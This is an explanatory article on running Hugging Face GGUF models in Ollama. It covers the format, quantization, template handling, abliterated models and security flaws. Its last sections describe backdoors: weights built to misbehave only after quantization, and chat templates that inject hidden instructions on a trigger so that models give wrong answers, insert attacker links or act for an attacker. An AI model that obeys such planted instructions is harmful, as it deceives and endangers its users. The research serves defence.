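# Running any GGUF model from Hugging Face in Ollama

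## How Ollama came to run any GGUF file on Hugging Face

Ollama is a free program for running language models on one's own computer. It works with open-weight models such as Meta's Llama or Google's Gemma, whose developers publish the weights (the billions of trained numbers that make up the model) for anyone to download. When a user types `ollama run gemma4`, Ollama downloads the model and opens a chat in the terminal. Other software on the machine can send prompts to the same model through a local programming interface. Since October 2024, the command has also accepted the name of a repository on Hugging Face, the largest public host of models, if the repository contains a GGUF file. This gave users access to tens of thousands of files that other people had uploaded, in addition to the fairly small catalogue that Ollama publishes.

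GGUF comes from llama.cpp, an open-source engine for running language models that Georgi Gerganov released in March 2023. Willison (2026), in *ggml.ai joins Hugging Face to ensure the long-term progress of Local AI*, credits that release with making it possible to run a language model on consumer hardware. Gerganov originally wanted to run one model on a MacBook at 4-bit precision, and he wrote the code in one evening. In February 2026 his company, ggml.ai, joined Hugging Face, so the people behind the format now work for the main host of GGUF files.

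### What a GGUF file holds

Developers usually publish a model as a folder, with the weights in several large files and a scatter of smaller ones for the settings and the tokenizer (the component that cuts text into the units a model processes). A GGUF file packs all of this into one. The specification from ggml, the software library beneath llama.cpp, lays the file out in this order:

- **Header.** The four letters GGUF, the version of the format (currently 3), the number of tensors and the number of metadata entries. A tensor is one block of weights, for example the attention weights of a single layer.
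- **Metadata.** A list of keys and values: the model's architecture, its context length, the tokenizer's vocabulary and, under the key `tokenizer.chat_template`, the chat template, a small program that turns a conversation into the exact text the model reads.
- **Tensor table.** For each tensor, its name, its dimensions, the number format of its weights and the position where its data begin.
- **Weights.** The data themselves, which take up nearly all of the file.

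The key-value list was the main advance over GGUF's predecessors. Those formats had no field for the architecture, and adding a new setting broke every program that read them. With named keys, developers can add information, and older software skips any keys it does not recognise.

Some standard keys record who quantized the model, its source repository and its parent model. ggml recommends them for tracking provenance, but all of them are optional, and whoever writes the file fills them in. The specification also allows the weights to differ from the developer's originals, though the writer should record the difference somewhere.

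Such differences are normal, because most people download GGUF files to get a quantized model. Quantization stores each weight in fewer bits. Roughly, the software takes a small block of neighbouring weights, stores a scale for the block, and rounds each weight to one of a few levels on that scale (4 bits allow sixteen levels).

The documentation for llama.cpp's *quantize* tool has figures for Llama 3.1 8B, which has about 8.03 billion weights. At 16 bits per weight, the model takes up 8.03 billion × 16 ÷ 8, or about 16.1 billion bytes (14.96 GiB). The common type Q4_K_M averages 4.89 bits per weight, which reduces the size to about 4.9 billion bytes (4.58 GiB). The average is above 4 because the method keeps some tensors at higher precision and because the scales also take up space. Willison (2024), in *llm-gguf*, downloaded a Q4_K_M file of this model from Hugging Face, and it was 4.92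 GB.

Many people can run the model only because of this saving, since llama.cpp's documentation says a model needs about as much memory as the size of its file. A laptop with 8 GB of memory might run the smaller version but can't run the larger one. The smaller version also generates text faster, at 72 tokens per second compared with 29 in llama.cpp's benchmark, though it processed the prompt slightly more slowly.

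Quantization loses some accuracy, and how much depends partly on the quantizer (the person or group who makes the file). The quantizer can give the tool an "importance matrix", a set of measurements showing which weights need the most careful rounding, and can choose a different type for individual tensors. Two people who start from the same model and follow good practice can therefore upload different Q4_K_M files.

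### The manual route

Before October 2024, the easy way to get a model was from the Ollama library, the official collection on Ollama's site. Its models have one-word names, such as `gemma4`. Users could also upload models to the site, under names that begin with their username, such as `jmorganca/mymodel`. Ollama's *Importing a model* (2024) already had a section on sharing models this way in August 2024. In the Ollama guide of November 2026, users share a model by creating an account, registering a public key and running `ollama push`.

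Anything that was only on Hugging Face took more work. Needham, in *Ollama*, a blog post of October 2023, went through the whole job with a model called MistralLite. The first step was to install Hugging Face's command-line tool and download one file of over 4 GB, being careful to name it, because otherwise the tool would fetch every version in the repository. The second was to write a Modelfile, Ollama's recipe file, which in this case needed a single line:

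```
FROM ./downloads/mistrallite.Q4_K_M.gguf
```

Then `ollama create mistrallite -f Modelfile` registered the model, and `ollama run mistrallite` started it. A search for "GGUF" on Hugging Face returned a little over 1,000 models at the time.

Besides pointing to the weights, a Modelfile can set a system prompt (standing instructions that the model receives before the user's first message), sampling settings such as temperature, and a chat template. The Ollama import guide of May 2024 described the template as optional but warned that many chat models need one to answer correctly. From version 0.1.42, Ollama could choose a template during a manual import based on the GGUF file's metadata, and it printed the template's name, such as `gemma-instruct`. Writing a template into the Modelfile turned this detection off.

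On 10 October 2024, Miessler (2024) was still teaching the manual route in *How to Use Hugging Face Models with Ollama*, and estimated that it took about four minutes. Miessler wrote the tutorial because Ollama offered only "a couple dozen" models (a loose count), while Hugging Face had vastly more. Miessler chose an "uncensored" variant of Llama 3.1 for writing fiction.

### October 2024

Within days, a new command made the manual steps unnecessary. *Unlock Custom Quantization for Hugging Face Models Locally with Ollama* (Maurya, 2024), last updated on 19 October, describes the command, and *Leverage the Power of 45k, free, Hugging Face Models with Spring AI* (Tzolov and Vitale, 2024) showed Java programmers how to use it on 22 October. The command most likely appeared between 10 October, the date of Miessler's tutorial, and 19 October, although a tutorial on the old method does not prove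 that the new one was unavailable that day.

The documentation from Hugging Face counted 45,000 public GGUF checkpoints, all of them reachable with one command and no Modelfile. Even allowing for different ways of counting, that is a huge increase on Needham's figure of a year before. The command has this form:

```
ollama run hf.co/{username}/{repository}:{quantization}
```

### From the command to a running model

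The first part of the name, `hf.co` or `huggingface.co`, is a host. If a name has no host, Ollama requests the model from its own registry, the server that distributes models. With either of these hosts, it sends the same kind of request to Hugging Face, which had built a service that behaves like an Ollama registry. The request contains the username, the repository and the tag, which is whatever follows the colon.

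Hugging Face then has to match the tag to a file, since a repository often holds a dozen or more quantizations of one model. The tag can be a quantization type, such as `IQ3_M` or `Q8_0`, in upper or lower case, or a full filename. If the user gives no tag, Hugging Face picks Q4_K_M. If the repository has no Q4_K_M file, Hugging Face picks "one reasonable quant type" by a rule it does not explain.

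What comes back is a manifest, a short list of the parts that make up the model. Each part has a size and a SHA-256 hash, a fingerprint that changes if even one byte of the part changes. A user who posted the 2026 forum thread *Ollama model registry provides wrong chat template* printed the manifest for a heavily quantized copy of Google's Gemma 4 26B. Apart from a small configuration record of 629 bytes, it had four parts:

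| Part | Size in bytes | Purpose |
|---|---|---|
| Model | 9,656,494,368 | The GGUF file |
| Projector | 1,193,058,528 | Converts images into a form the model can process |
| Template | 159 | The chat template, in Ollama's format |
| Params | 52 | Settings |

Ollama downloads the parts, computes the hash of each and compares it with the one in the manifest. It stores each part on disk in a file named after its hash, so two models that share a part need only one copy. Then it loads the weights and opens the chat.

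The hash check catches a damaged or incomplete download. It doesn't verify who made the file or how, because the manifest and the file both come from Hugging Face. If an uploader replaces the file, Hugging Face serves a new manifest with a new hash, and the check still passes.

Uploaders can replace files at any time, and the `hf.co` command has no documented way to request a particular revision. Hugging Face keeps the history of every repository, but the tags in its Ollama documentation are only quantization types and filenames. The same command can therefore fetch different files at different times. A model already on disk stays the same until the user pulls it again, though some software pulls automatically. Tzolov and Vitale's sample configuration does so whenever the application starts. They advise downloading the model ahead of time in production, but their reason is to avoid delays.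 Anyone who needs a fixed version can record the hash and compare it after each pull, or download a particular revision with Hugging Face's own tools and import it with a Modelfile.

A tag can also match two files at once. By August 2026 a user had reported in *Site problem for ollama pull* that a repository with "V6" in its name delivered version 5 of the model. The repository held a Q8_0 file of each version, and the tag `Q8_0` led to the older one without warning. Another participant confirmed this by requesting the manifests for the bare tag and both full filenames. The bare tag and the version 5 filename returned the same hash, and only the full version 6 filename returned the newer model. Outsiders cannot see why Hugging Face's service matched the tag to version 5.

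The user had followed Hugging Face's instructions, which are to open the page of the file one wants and copy the command from a menu there, but the menu shortened the choice to `Q8_0` and dropped the filename. Typing the full filename avoids this problem, though the uploader can still replace the file later with a different one under the same name.

"Any GGUF file" also had exceptions. The repository needs to have a GGUF file. In late 2024, NCGWRjason asked in *Questions about Ollama* about repositories that offer only safetensors files, the usual format for unquantized weights. Hugging Face's staff replied that Ollama could not run those directly and suggested looking for a GGUF conversion made by someone else. Very large models often come in several pieces, and babakgh reported in *Ollama run command doesn't works* an error when pulling a 70-billion-parameter Llama in that form.

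A model that downloads successfully might still not run, because the engine has to support its architecture. Liquid AI, a developer of small models, warned users that Ollama 0.17.0 failed on one whole branch of its LFM family. In the thread *500 Internal Server Error with Ollama*, from April 2026 or earlier, a user with two high-end graphics cards reported that a Qwen 3.5 variant downloaded intact but would not load.

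### Which template the model gets

A chat model receives a conversation as one long string of text, rather than a list of messages, with special markers where each turn begins and ends. Each model family has its own markers. NobodyWho's *What's in a GGUF, besides the weights* shows the same greeting in the formats of Gemma 4 and Liquid AI's LFM2, and the two look quite different. A model given the wrong markers will usually still answer, but the answer will be worse or odd.

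The GGUF file contains the developer's template, written in a template language called Jinja. Ollama uses Go's template language instead, so when it pulls a model from Hugging Face, Hugging Face supplies a matching Go template before sending the manifest.

Its documentation says the service reads the embedded Jinja template and picks a counterpart from a list of commonly used templates. The notes to *@huggingface/ollama-utils*, Hugging Face's code package for this job, instead describe converting the template, with a list of hand-written replacements for cases where conversion fails. Both descriptions are probably accurate for parts of the same process. Either way, the manifest contains a substitute for the developer's own template.

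According to the package notes, the conversion can produce a wrong template. It also has trouble with templates that are not "linear", meaning that they go back and alter earlier messages. DeepSeek's template, the example in the notes, deletes the model's written reasoning from previous turns before the next one starts, which is hard to reproduce with a template that only fills in blanks from top to bottom.

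An uploader can bypass all this by adding up to three small files to the repository. `template` holds a Go template that replaces the automatic choice, `system` sets a system prompt, and `params` sets the sampling parameters. These files were useful for fixing a bad match. They also let the uploader put text before anything the user types, even when the GGUF file contains exactly the model it is named after. Later research used templates to plant backdoors.

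In the Gemma 4 thread, a user who had noticed that many models "behave odd" found a mismatch between two chat templates. The template on the model's Hugging Face page was long and complex, but Ollama had received the 159-byte one in the manifest, which had room for a system prompt, a user message, the model's reply and little else. The GGUF file still contained the full Jinja template. Several of the big quantizers' repositories had the same fault, while the version in the Ollama library seemed to be fine.

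A long reply in the thread blamed Hugging Face's conversion step. Gemma 4's format also has to cover tool definitions, tool results, images and a reasoning mode that the user can turn on and off, and the short template had no place for them. Ollama formats conversations for the library version with purpose-written code, which it might not use for a file from `hf.co`. The reply is an informed guess that nobody from Hugging Face confirmed in the thread, but it fits the evidence well. If a quantizer had damaged the template, the copy inside the file would have been the bad one, and the fault probably wouldn't have appeared in several people's uploads at once.

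The download process would not have caught this, because the 159 bytes matched their hash. The model loaded and would probably have answered a simple question sensibly. Somebody who gave it tools could easily have concluded that Gemma 4 was bad at using them, or that the quantization had ruined the model.

### Ollama 0.30

The failures to load came from Ollama's engine, which Ollama changed in mid-2026. In May, PenguinPulse's *Ollama v0.30.0-rc17 Shifts to llama.cpp* (2026) described a test version that used llama.cpp directly, whereas earlier versions used Ollama's own engine, built on the ggml library. Ollama's *Improved performance and model support with GGUF* (2026) announced the finished release on 5 June. The new version could run more model families without special work, including Liquid AI's LFM, as well as fine-tuned models from Unsloth, which publishes many GGUF files. Ollama also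 measured speed increases of up to 20 per cent on NVIDIA hardware. On Apple computers, llama.cpp works alongside a separate engine, MLX.

The announcement's section on running GGUF models from Hugging Face describes the manual route of 2023, which was to download the file, write a Modelfile with a `FROM` line and run `ollama create`. It does not mention `hf.co`. The short route still existed: the August 2026 report about the two Q8_0 files concerned an `ollama run hf.co/...` command, and Hugging Face's service was still returning manifests for it. Releasebot's *Ollama Release Notes* (2026) collects the release notes from late October to 21 November, by which time Ollama had reached version 0.40.17. They include further llama.cpp updates but no change to downloads from Hugging Face.

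It is less clear which template Ollama now uses. According to its source code, version 0.30.8, from 12 June, starts llama.cpp's server as a separate process and passes the work to it (Ollama, 2026). llama.cpp can interpret Jinja and by default uses the template inside the GGUF file. If Ollama kept that default, files from `hf.co` would now get the developer's template and the Gemma 4 problem would disappear. But the Ollama Modelfile reference of November 2026 still defines templates in Go syntax and does not specify whether a Go or a Jinja template has priority when a download includes both.

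Users can print the Go template that came with the download by running `ollama show --modelfile` followed by the model's name. The Jinja original is on the model's Hugging Face page. If the Go template is a few lines long and the Jinja original is pages long, it is worth trying the model with tools and a longer conversation before relying on it.

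## What the feature put within reach, 2024 to 2026

Hugging Face's documentation for the `hf.co` command suggests four models to try. One is a straightforward conversion of a Meta model. Somebody had modified each of the other three before making the GGUF file, so a user who ran one was trusting others besides the original developer.

### Four examples

The plain conversion is Llama 3.2 1B, a small chat model, in a version by the quantizer bartowski. Re-quantization of this kind is meant to change only the precision of the weights. The model's tags, as copied in Mixpeek's *Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct-GGUF*, name Meta's model as the source. Meta can vouch for that original, but not for the conversion, which only bartowski can vouch for. This split is typical because the quantizer is usually a third party, according to *What You Sign Is Not What You Run* (Liu and Tsai, 2026). Some quantizers explain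 their work, as bartowski does in the card for another model, *SuperNova Medius GGUF*, which gives the llama.cpp release used and a link to the original. On bartowski's *Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct-GGUF* page, a user asked, "How did you convert it?"

Humanish Llama 3 8B is a fine-tune, a finished model trained further on new examples. Its maker, the group HumanLLMs, wanted more conversational answers. According to HumanLLMs' *Human-Like-Llama3-8B-Instruct* (the model's later name), the training data were 10,884 samples, each with a casual and a formal answer, generated with Llama 3 models. Training took about two hours and twenty minutes on two data-centre GPUs. The group reported that training lowered the model's score on an instruction-following test from 74.08 to 64.97. HumanLLMs is responsible for the training and bartowski for the quantization.

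SuperNova Medius combines two other techniques, distillation and merging. In distillation, a developer trains a smaller model to imitate the outputs of a larger one. In a merge, the developer combines the weights of several models into one. Arcee AI's *SuperNova Medius GGUF* describes a 14-billion-parameter Qwen model distilled from two much larger models, Llama 3.1 405B and Qwen2.5 72B. Charles Goddard of Arcee AI explained that the two distillations produced separate models, which needed a shared vocabulary before they could be merged. The company also added its own fine-tune "for flavor". Arcee AI made the GGUF files too, so it is responsible for every step after Qwen's. However, the family tree on the model's page lists the files as a quantization of Qwen2.5-14B and omits the steps in between.

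The last example is an abliterated 8-billion-parameter Llama, meaning a version altered after release so that it rarely refuses requests. The uploader, mlabonne, published the GGUF files, and Meta's reputation is no guide to how the altered model behaves. Hugging Face puts the label "Safe" beside every file in the repository, including the README. The label applies only to the files themselves and doesn't indicate which requests the model will fulfill.

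Uploaders write most of this information themselves, and they often get it wrong. A study of 1.82 million Hugging Face models, summarised in *When Models Meet Users* (2026), found that 96 per cent had at least one important metadata field missing or incorrect.

### How much there was to download

The number of public GGUF models on Hugging Face rose from the 45,000 "checkpoints" of October 2024 to 176,000 by May 2026, according to the company's chief executive, Delangue (2026). *Five Malicious AI Models on Hugging Face Hid a Windows Trojan* (Faisal, 2026) reports that a scan by the security project Malspark on 26 November 2026 found 226,310 GGUF repositories, about 7 per cent of the 3,273,389 public model repositories in the scan.

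The three figures may not count the same thing. "Models" and "repositories" probably mean nearly the same thing, but a "checkpoint" could be a repository or a single file. If all three figures count repositories, the total grew about fivefold in two years.

Growth picked up in 2026. According to Delangue's post, new GGUF models averaged roughly 5,100 a month from October to February and 9,200 a month in March and April. He suggests that new open-weight releases and automated quantization are the likely causes. Between the May and November counts, the total rose by about 7,700 a month.

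All of this measures supply, and much of that supply consists of the same models published more than once. *EvoCache* (2026), a paper on faster ways to deliver models, examined the 1,000 most-downloaded GGUF repositories in August. Of the 100 most popular models, 61 were available from at least two independent publishers. The researchers grouped files from different publishers that had the same model and quantization settings. In 98.1 per cent of the groups, no two publishers had an identical file. Someone who searches for a popular model therefore has to choose between several files that look equivalent but differ.

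Use is also far more concentrated than supply. Across all of Hugging Face, 1.5 per cent of repositories account for 99.2 per cent of downloads, according to theCUBE Research. Downloads are only a rough measure of use, because they count requests for certain files. Friedman explains in *Reading Hugging Face's Download Distribution as a Signal About Compute Markets* that the count includes automated systems and repeat requests by the same person. None of these figures separates Ollama's pulls from those of other programs, so they don't show how many people use the `hf.co` command or which models they run with it.

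### The dispute over abliterated models

By July 2026, Hugging Face hosted more than 6,500 models tagged "abliterated", "uncensored" or "heretic", according to *Hugging Face appears to be hosting a load of models* (Stokel-Walker, 2026). The figure isn't limited to GGUF files, and it is only about 0.2 per cent of the models on the site. Still, these models weren't hidden, since Hugging Face had recommended one of them in its own instructions for Ollama.

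Hugging Face's content policy prohibits models designed to disrupt systems, gain unauthorised access or generate malicious code. The word "designed" makes the rule hard to apply to abliterated models, which will answer questions about malware but also questions about medicine, sex or crime fiction that the original model might have refused. Whether a model counts as designed for attacks can depend on how the uploader describes it.

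In early October 2026 the company removed a model whose name advertised it for offensive cyber operations. In November, Stokel-Walker found other models still on the site that advertised the same purpose, so if the company was judging models by their marketing, it was not doing so consistently. The company did not answer questions about why it had removed only that one. The uploader of the removed model still had several unrestricted models on the site, at least one of which required users to accept conditions before downloading.

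George Kurtz, chief executive of the security company CrowdStrike, called abliterated models "certainly problematic", because open-weight models are now nearly as capable as the best closed ones and anyone can get them without guardrails. Philipp Emanuel Weidmann, who develops a tool for removing refusals, regards safety training as censorship. Weidmann considers the altered model just "an answering machine" and thinks its existence doesn't show that anyone will use it for harm. Andrew Arditi, whose 2024 research helped lay the scientific basis for abliteration, felt "a bit torn".

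Some evidence supports Kurtz's worry. In September, Anthropic tested a leading open-weight model and found it could write working exploits for known browser flaws in 12 per cent of attempts. With its safety restrictions removed, the model complied with every harmful request in a separate test. So the published model already had the ability, and its refusals had been preventing some harmful responses. The tests don't show how many attackers got their models from Hugging Face, or how many would have managed without it.

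Alan Woodward, a cybersecurity expert at the University of Surrey, made the more careful argument. He accepted that determined criminals could remove the safeguards themselves, but thought that handing out finished models to everyone was different. This seems right. The disagreement is about how many people are willing to misuse a model but unable or too lazy to alter one, and none of the four offered an estimate.

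Nvidia may soon decide what Hugging Face hosts. On 3 September 2026, Huang (2026) announced in *NVIDIA to Acquire Hugging Face* that Nvidia had agreed to buy the company for about $12.9 billion. The purchase would include ggml.ai, the company behind GGUF and llama.cpp. Huang promised that the site would stay open to models from every developer and would not require Nvidia hardware. The announcement mentions safety improvements but no change to the rules on uncensored models, and it gives no closing date. In November, Stokel-Walker referred to Nvidia's "purchase" of Hugging Face but linked only to this announcement, so it is unclear whether the deal has gone through.

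### Broken files in Ollama's own library

In *Broken on Arrival*, Patodiya (2026) ran the model files from Ollama's own, much smaller library in August 2026 to test whether they worked.

The study covered 15 families of models in the library. It included all 305 versions that were trained to follow instructions, could write code, were labelled with their quantization and were no larger than 8 GB. Patodiya added 22 files from 12 popular GGUF repositories on Hugging Face. Patodiya first tested each file on 15 Python tasks that are easy for working models. If a file solved two or fewer, while high-precision versions of the same model solved at least eight, Patodiya tested it on all 164 tasks of HumanEval+, a coding benchmark. Files that solved under 10 per cent of those were classed as non-functional.

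Seven library files were non-functional. Six solved none of the 164 tasks, and the seventh solved six. Four were 2-bit or 3-bit versions of Qwen2.5-Coder 3B, two of Llama 3.2 1B and one of Phi-3.5-mini. None crashed, and they produced text at normal speed, but one answered a request for a simple function with nonsense that began "program9 demon1 bil mess".

Seven out of 305 is 2.3 per cent. The rate rises to 14.6 per cent among the 48 low-bit files of models with up to four billion parameters, though Patodiya picked out that group after seeing the results. People whose computers have little memory are the most likely to choose such files. The library's version of the same Qwen model solved 132 tasks at 4 bits, the usual default for pulls from Hugging Face.

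To find the cause, Patodiya quantized five of the failed models again from the developers' original weights, without an importance matrix. The results matched the library's files in every tensor. So the files weren't corrupt, and a check of where they came from would have found nothing wrong. Ollama had quantized the right weights with a standard method, and the method had ruined them. Adding an importance matrix rescued most of the Qwen versions:

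| Qwen2.5-Coder 3B | Library file | Patodiya's versions with an importance matrix | bartowski's file on Hugging Face |
|---|---|---|---|
| Q2_K | 0 | 106–113 | 104 |
| Q3_K_M | 0 | 76–89 | 81 |
| Q3_K_L | 0 | 80–86 | 77 |

(Scores are tasks solved out of 164. The ranges come from two different calibration texts.)

The fourth version, Q3_K_S, stayed weak whatever Patodiya did. The missing matrix can't be the whole explanation, because the family's smaller 1.5B model still worked when quantized the same way without one. Someone had to run the files to find out which would fail, because the recipe wasn't enough to predict it.

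The count of seven non-functional files is also a minimum. The study counted a file only if a high-precision version of the same model worked, and full tests found eight more files that solved 16 tasks or fewer, seven of them from a model that did badly at every precision. A further check of 66 files that had passed the first screen found no non-functional ones. Patodiya tested only Python coding, so the results don't give a failure rate for other uses.

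Of the 22 files from Hugging Face, 20 worked. The other two, both from the quantizer TheBloke, contained no chat template, so Ollama used a generic one and the model went off task and generated invented conversations. With the right template, their scores rose from 16 and 18 tasks to 98 and 101. Ollama's own versions of that model had worked all along. The sample is too small, and too weighted towards popular repositories, to show which catalogue has more bad files.

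### What the library provides

A single publisher chooses each library model and can correct it, and the model usually comes with a suitable template. TheBloke's files and the earlier trouble with Gemma 4 show why that matters. But Patodiya found no documented functional testing of library files and no statement of how Ollama had quantized them. In October 2026, the five broken files that Patodiya rebuilt were still in the library, byte-for-byte unchanged, with no warning on their pages. Patodiya's 15-task screen takes about 30 seconds per file, so Ollama could easily test at least its low-bit versions before publishing them.

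These benefits don't extend to everything on Ollama's site, which also carries user uploads. KIberblick's *Trojaner in GGUF-Modellen auf Hugging Face* (2026) reported that in late November the site was still offering a malicious upload after Hugging Face had disabled its own copies.

In *Running Hugging Face models on Ollama*, Cowley favours the larger catalogue for its fine-tunes and quantizations that the library doesn't have, and for privacy and control over one's own models. But a library model also runs locally and offers just as much privacy and control. The real gain is the choice of files, which sometimes improves quality. At three quantization levels of Qwen2.5-Coder 3B, a volunteer's upload worked when the official file did not. New models can also arrive sooner when anyone may convert them, provided that the user's version of Ollama can run them. Researchers benefit too. Patodiya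 could diagnose the library's files only because the original weights and other people's conversions were public.

Users did lose a gatekeeper, but it had never kept much out. They could already import models manually, and vanilj published a copy of Arcee AI's model on Ollama's own site as *supernova-medius*. The `hf.co` command made importing easier, which matters because many people who would never write a Modelfile will paste a command. Those people are also the least likely to notice that a stranger's template or system prompt came with the model.

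Cowley advises them to stick to popular providers such as Unsloth. This advice is sensible but limited. At the two quantization levels where the library's files had failed, Unsloth's versions of Llama 3.2 1B solved one of Patodiya's 15 easy tasks at one level and four at the other.

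## How a GGUF file can be altered: findings from 2024 to 2026

GGUF avoids one danger of pickle files, the format of many models on Hugging Face. Pickle is Python's built-in way of saving objects. A pickle file contains instructions for rebuilding those objects, which can include a call to almost any Python function, so loading a malicious file runs the attacker's code. A GGUF file has no such instructions. The program that opens it reads numbers and text into memory, and Ollama ignores any Python scripts in the repository.

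The chat template is a partial exception because it is a small program. In 2024 Patrick Peng found that llama-cpp-python, a Python wrapper for llama.cpp, ran templates without a sandbox, so a crafted template could run code on the user's machine. Fogel, Hofman and colleagues (2026) point out in *Inference-Time Backdoors via Hidden Instructions in LLM Chat Templates* that sandboxing solved this because ordinary templates don't need the Python features that the attack used. The wrapper has included the fix since version 0.2.72.

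That leaves bugs in the software that reads the file, and changes to the weights or the template that affect what the model writes.

### Bugs in Ollama

Ollama stores each downloaded part of a model in a file named after the hash in the manifest. Before version 0.1.34, it did not properly check that the hash consisted of 64 hexadecimal digits. A malicious registry could send a path to another folder instead, and Ollama would write the file there. Overwriting certain files could let the attacker run code. The *CVE-2024-37032* entry in the security company Wiz's vulnerability database rates the bug as critical and dates its discovery to May 2024.

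To exploit the bug this way, an attacker needed Ollama to contact a registry they controlled. With `hf.co`, Hugging Face writes the manifest, so an ordinary uploader can't set the hash field. The bug also came to light about five months before the `hf.co` command appeared.

Later bugs were in the code that reads GGUF files. A GGUF file records values such as how long each piece of text is and where each tensor begins, and safe code checks them against the actual file. Ollama's code failed to do this several times.

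Researchers at Sonar found that a crafted file for one family of Llama models could make Ollama versions before 0.7.0 write outside their allocated memory, Cyber Security News reported. This kind of bug can sometimes let an attacker run code.

INCIBE's *CVE-2026-7482* (2026) describes a different problem in Ollama versions before 0.17.1. A file could declare a tensor longer than the file itself. When Ollama quantized such a file, it read past the end into other memory and copied the contents into the new model. The leaked data could include passwords for other services, system prompts and other users' conversations. The Hacker News' *Ollama Vulnerability* (2026) reported that the problem likely affected over 300,000 servers.

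In this case, the attacker sends a file to somebody else's Ollama server, has the server quantize it, and then has it send the result to a registry the attacker controls, rather than uploading a model and waiting for downloads. According to OSV's *CVE-2026-7482* (2026), this required no login. Pulling a model to a laptop that nobody else could reach did not expose the user to this attack, which threatened people who had left a server open to the network. CERT/CC, a US centre that coordinates reports of software flaws, describes a very similar bug as CVE-2026-5757. The two may overlap, and it is unclear whether 0.17.1 fixes both.

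INCIBE's *CVE-2026-65315* (2026) describes a bug from July 2026 that a downloaded file could trigger. A file of under one kilobyte, fetched through an ordinary pull, could declare enormous lengths, so that Ollama tried to reserve far too much memory and crashed. A crash is much less serious than a leak, but the notice identifies the faulty code by a revision number, and it is unclear which release, if any, fixed it.

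Anyone who keeps Ollama up to date is well past versions 0.1.34, 0.7.0 and 0.17.1, but updating does not protect against a tampered model in a file that Ollama reads correctly.

### Weights that change character when rounded

Quantization loses information because it rounds the weights. If the permitted levels in a block of weights are 0.01 apart, every weight between 0.025 and 0.035 becomes 0.03. A huge number of different full-precision models therefore become exactly the same quantized model, even though they may behave differently before rounding.

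An attacker can use this slack to hide bad behavior in a model. The attacker starts with a model that misbehaves, works out how far each weight can move without rounding to a different level, and retrains the model within those limits until it behaves well. The attacker then publishes the retrained model, and the bad behavior returns when someone quantizes it.

Researchers had already shown that this attack works with simple rounding. GGUF's more complex types are harder to attack because each block's scale depends on its weights, so changing one weight can shift the rounding levels for its neighbours. *Mind the Gap* (Egashira, Staab and colleagues, 2025) presented the first attack on these types. It starts from the quantization error, the difference between a full-precision weight and its rounded version, which leaves enough room to hide a second behaviour.

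This means a careful conversion can be harmful even if the developer's original model passes testing. The person who quantized the model may be honest and have accurate records, and anyone who repeated the quantization with the same settings would get the same harmful file.

The attacker has to control the full-precision weights, so they can't use this attack on Meta's or Google's own releases. It suits someone who publishes a fine-tune or a merge and hopes that a well-known quantizer will convert it. An attacker who uploads GGUF files directly doesn't need this attack unless someone is going to compare the files with the original.

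The obvious defence is to test the quantized file itself, at the precision people will use. Patodiya's broken library files show that this is worth doing even when nobody is malicious. But a test for broken files is easier to design, because a broken model fails at almost everything, while a deliberately altered one might fail only on questions the tester never thinks to ask.

### Hidden instructions in the chat template

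Changing a model's weights takes training and some expertise, but changing its chat template takes only a file editor. *LLM Backdoors at the Inference Level* (Fogel, July 2025) showed what such an edit makes possible. Fogel works for Pillar Security, which sells a product for detecting files altered this way.

The altered template checks whether the user's message meets a condition. If it does, the template adds instructions that the user never sees, and the model receives them as part of its ordinary input. In Fogel's demonstration, Phi-4-mini, running with Microsoft's own weights, behaved normally until somebody asked for web-page code, then added a malicious script.

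Fogel also found that Hugging Face's website displayed the template from only the first GGUF file in a repository. An uploader could put a clean template in that file and an altered one in the Q4_K_M version that most people download, and a user who checked the template on the page would not see the alteration.

Pillar reported this to Hugging Face on 6 June 2025. A week later, Hugging Face replied that it considered the behaviour a matter of how the site displays templates, not a vulnerability. It planned no immediate change but said it would consider the point in future designs. LM Studio, a desktop program that loads embedded templates automatically, did not commit to a fix either, and answered that users are responsible for reviewing and trusting what they download.

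### The test on eighteen models

To find out how general the problem is beyond a single model, Fogel and researchers at Fujitsu tested eighteen models from seven families, from 1 billion to 72 billion parameters. They ran each model with the clean template and with the altered one, in both cases with and without the trigger, a short phrase that could easily occur in a normal question. Comparing these four conditions separates the effect of the altered template from any effect of the phrase alone.

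In the first attack, the hidden instructions were to give plausible but wrong answers. Each model answered 500 factual questions in each condition. Average accuracy fell from 89.6 per cent with the clean template and no trigger to 14.8 per cent with the altered template and the trigger. In the two other conditions, each model's largest change in accuracy averaged only 1.7 percentage points.

The wrong answers were fluent and close to the truth. Llama 3.1 8B named Sydney as the capital of Australia and Aldous Huxley as the author of *1984*. The 70-billion-parameter Llama got roughly one question in 500 right. Qwen3 4B was the exception and still answered 68 per cent correctly.

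The second attack told the model to include a web address chosen by the attacker. Models did so only when both the altered template and the trigger were present. The average success rate across the models was then about 91 per cent when the address was in plain view, 81 when the model had to hide it in the page's code, and 68 when it had to encode it.

The other conditions looked normal because, without the trigger, the altered template produces exactly the same text as the clean one, so the model gets the same input. A benchmark can't reveal the backdoor unless one of its questions contains the trigger. Patodiya's screen of 15 coding tasks is useful for finding broken files, but such a model would almost certainly pass it.

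Fogel and colleagues argue that the attack works because models are good at following instructions. The added text sits where developers have trained the model to expect instructions from whoever is in charge. The models that scored high on a test of following safety policies were also easy to subvert, though the researchers call this a correlation.

A later version of the paper extends the tests to agents, which are models that can use tools such as a browser or a bank account. With the trigger present, GPT-OSS 20B carried out the attacker's action in 69 per cent of test episodes, Mistral 8B in 61 per cent and Qwen3 8B in 19 per cent. Qwen's low figure isn't very reassuring, because the model rarely refused. When the attack failed, it was usually because the hidden instruction got lost in the model's long reasoning or the model ran out of space before acting.

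Defences that add warnings to the prompt did little to stop the attack. In a separate test on Mistral 8B, marking off untrusted text cut the attack's success rate from 83 to 79 per cent. Another defence reduced it to 36 per cent but left the agent unable to do its normal work.

### What the scanners look for, and what a comparison can find

The researchers uploaded two poisoned files to Hugging Face, and both passed every automatic check without a warning. They removed the files after recording the result. The checks look for known malware, unsafe code in formats such as pickle, and passwords or keys published by mistake. Hugging Face also uses commercial scanners from Protect AI and JFrog. All of these looked for dangerous code or leaked secrets, and a template that adds a sentence to a prompt contains neither. A "Safe" label on a GGUF file therefore didn't cover the text its template would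 add to the prompt.

Yet the change adds fewer than ten lines and is easy to see for anyone who looks. Fogel (2026), in *From Discovery to Large-Scale Validation*, advises organisations to compare the template in a GGUF file with the developer's original before using the model. The research team published a tool that extracts the templates from two GGUF files, compares their hashes and prints any lines that differ.

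The comparison requires a trustworthy copy of the original template. Developers often publish no GGUF file of their own, so the user has to find that copy somewhere else. A difference doesn't prove malice, because some quantizers correct mistakes in a developer's template or add tool support, so someone has to read and understand the changed lines. Even if the templates match exactly, the weights could still be altered.

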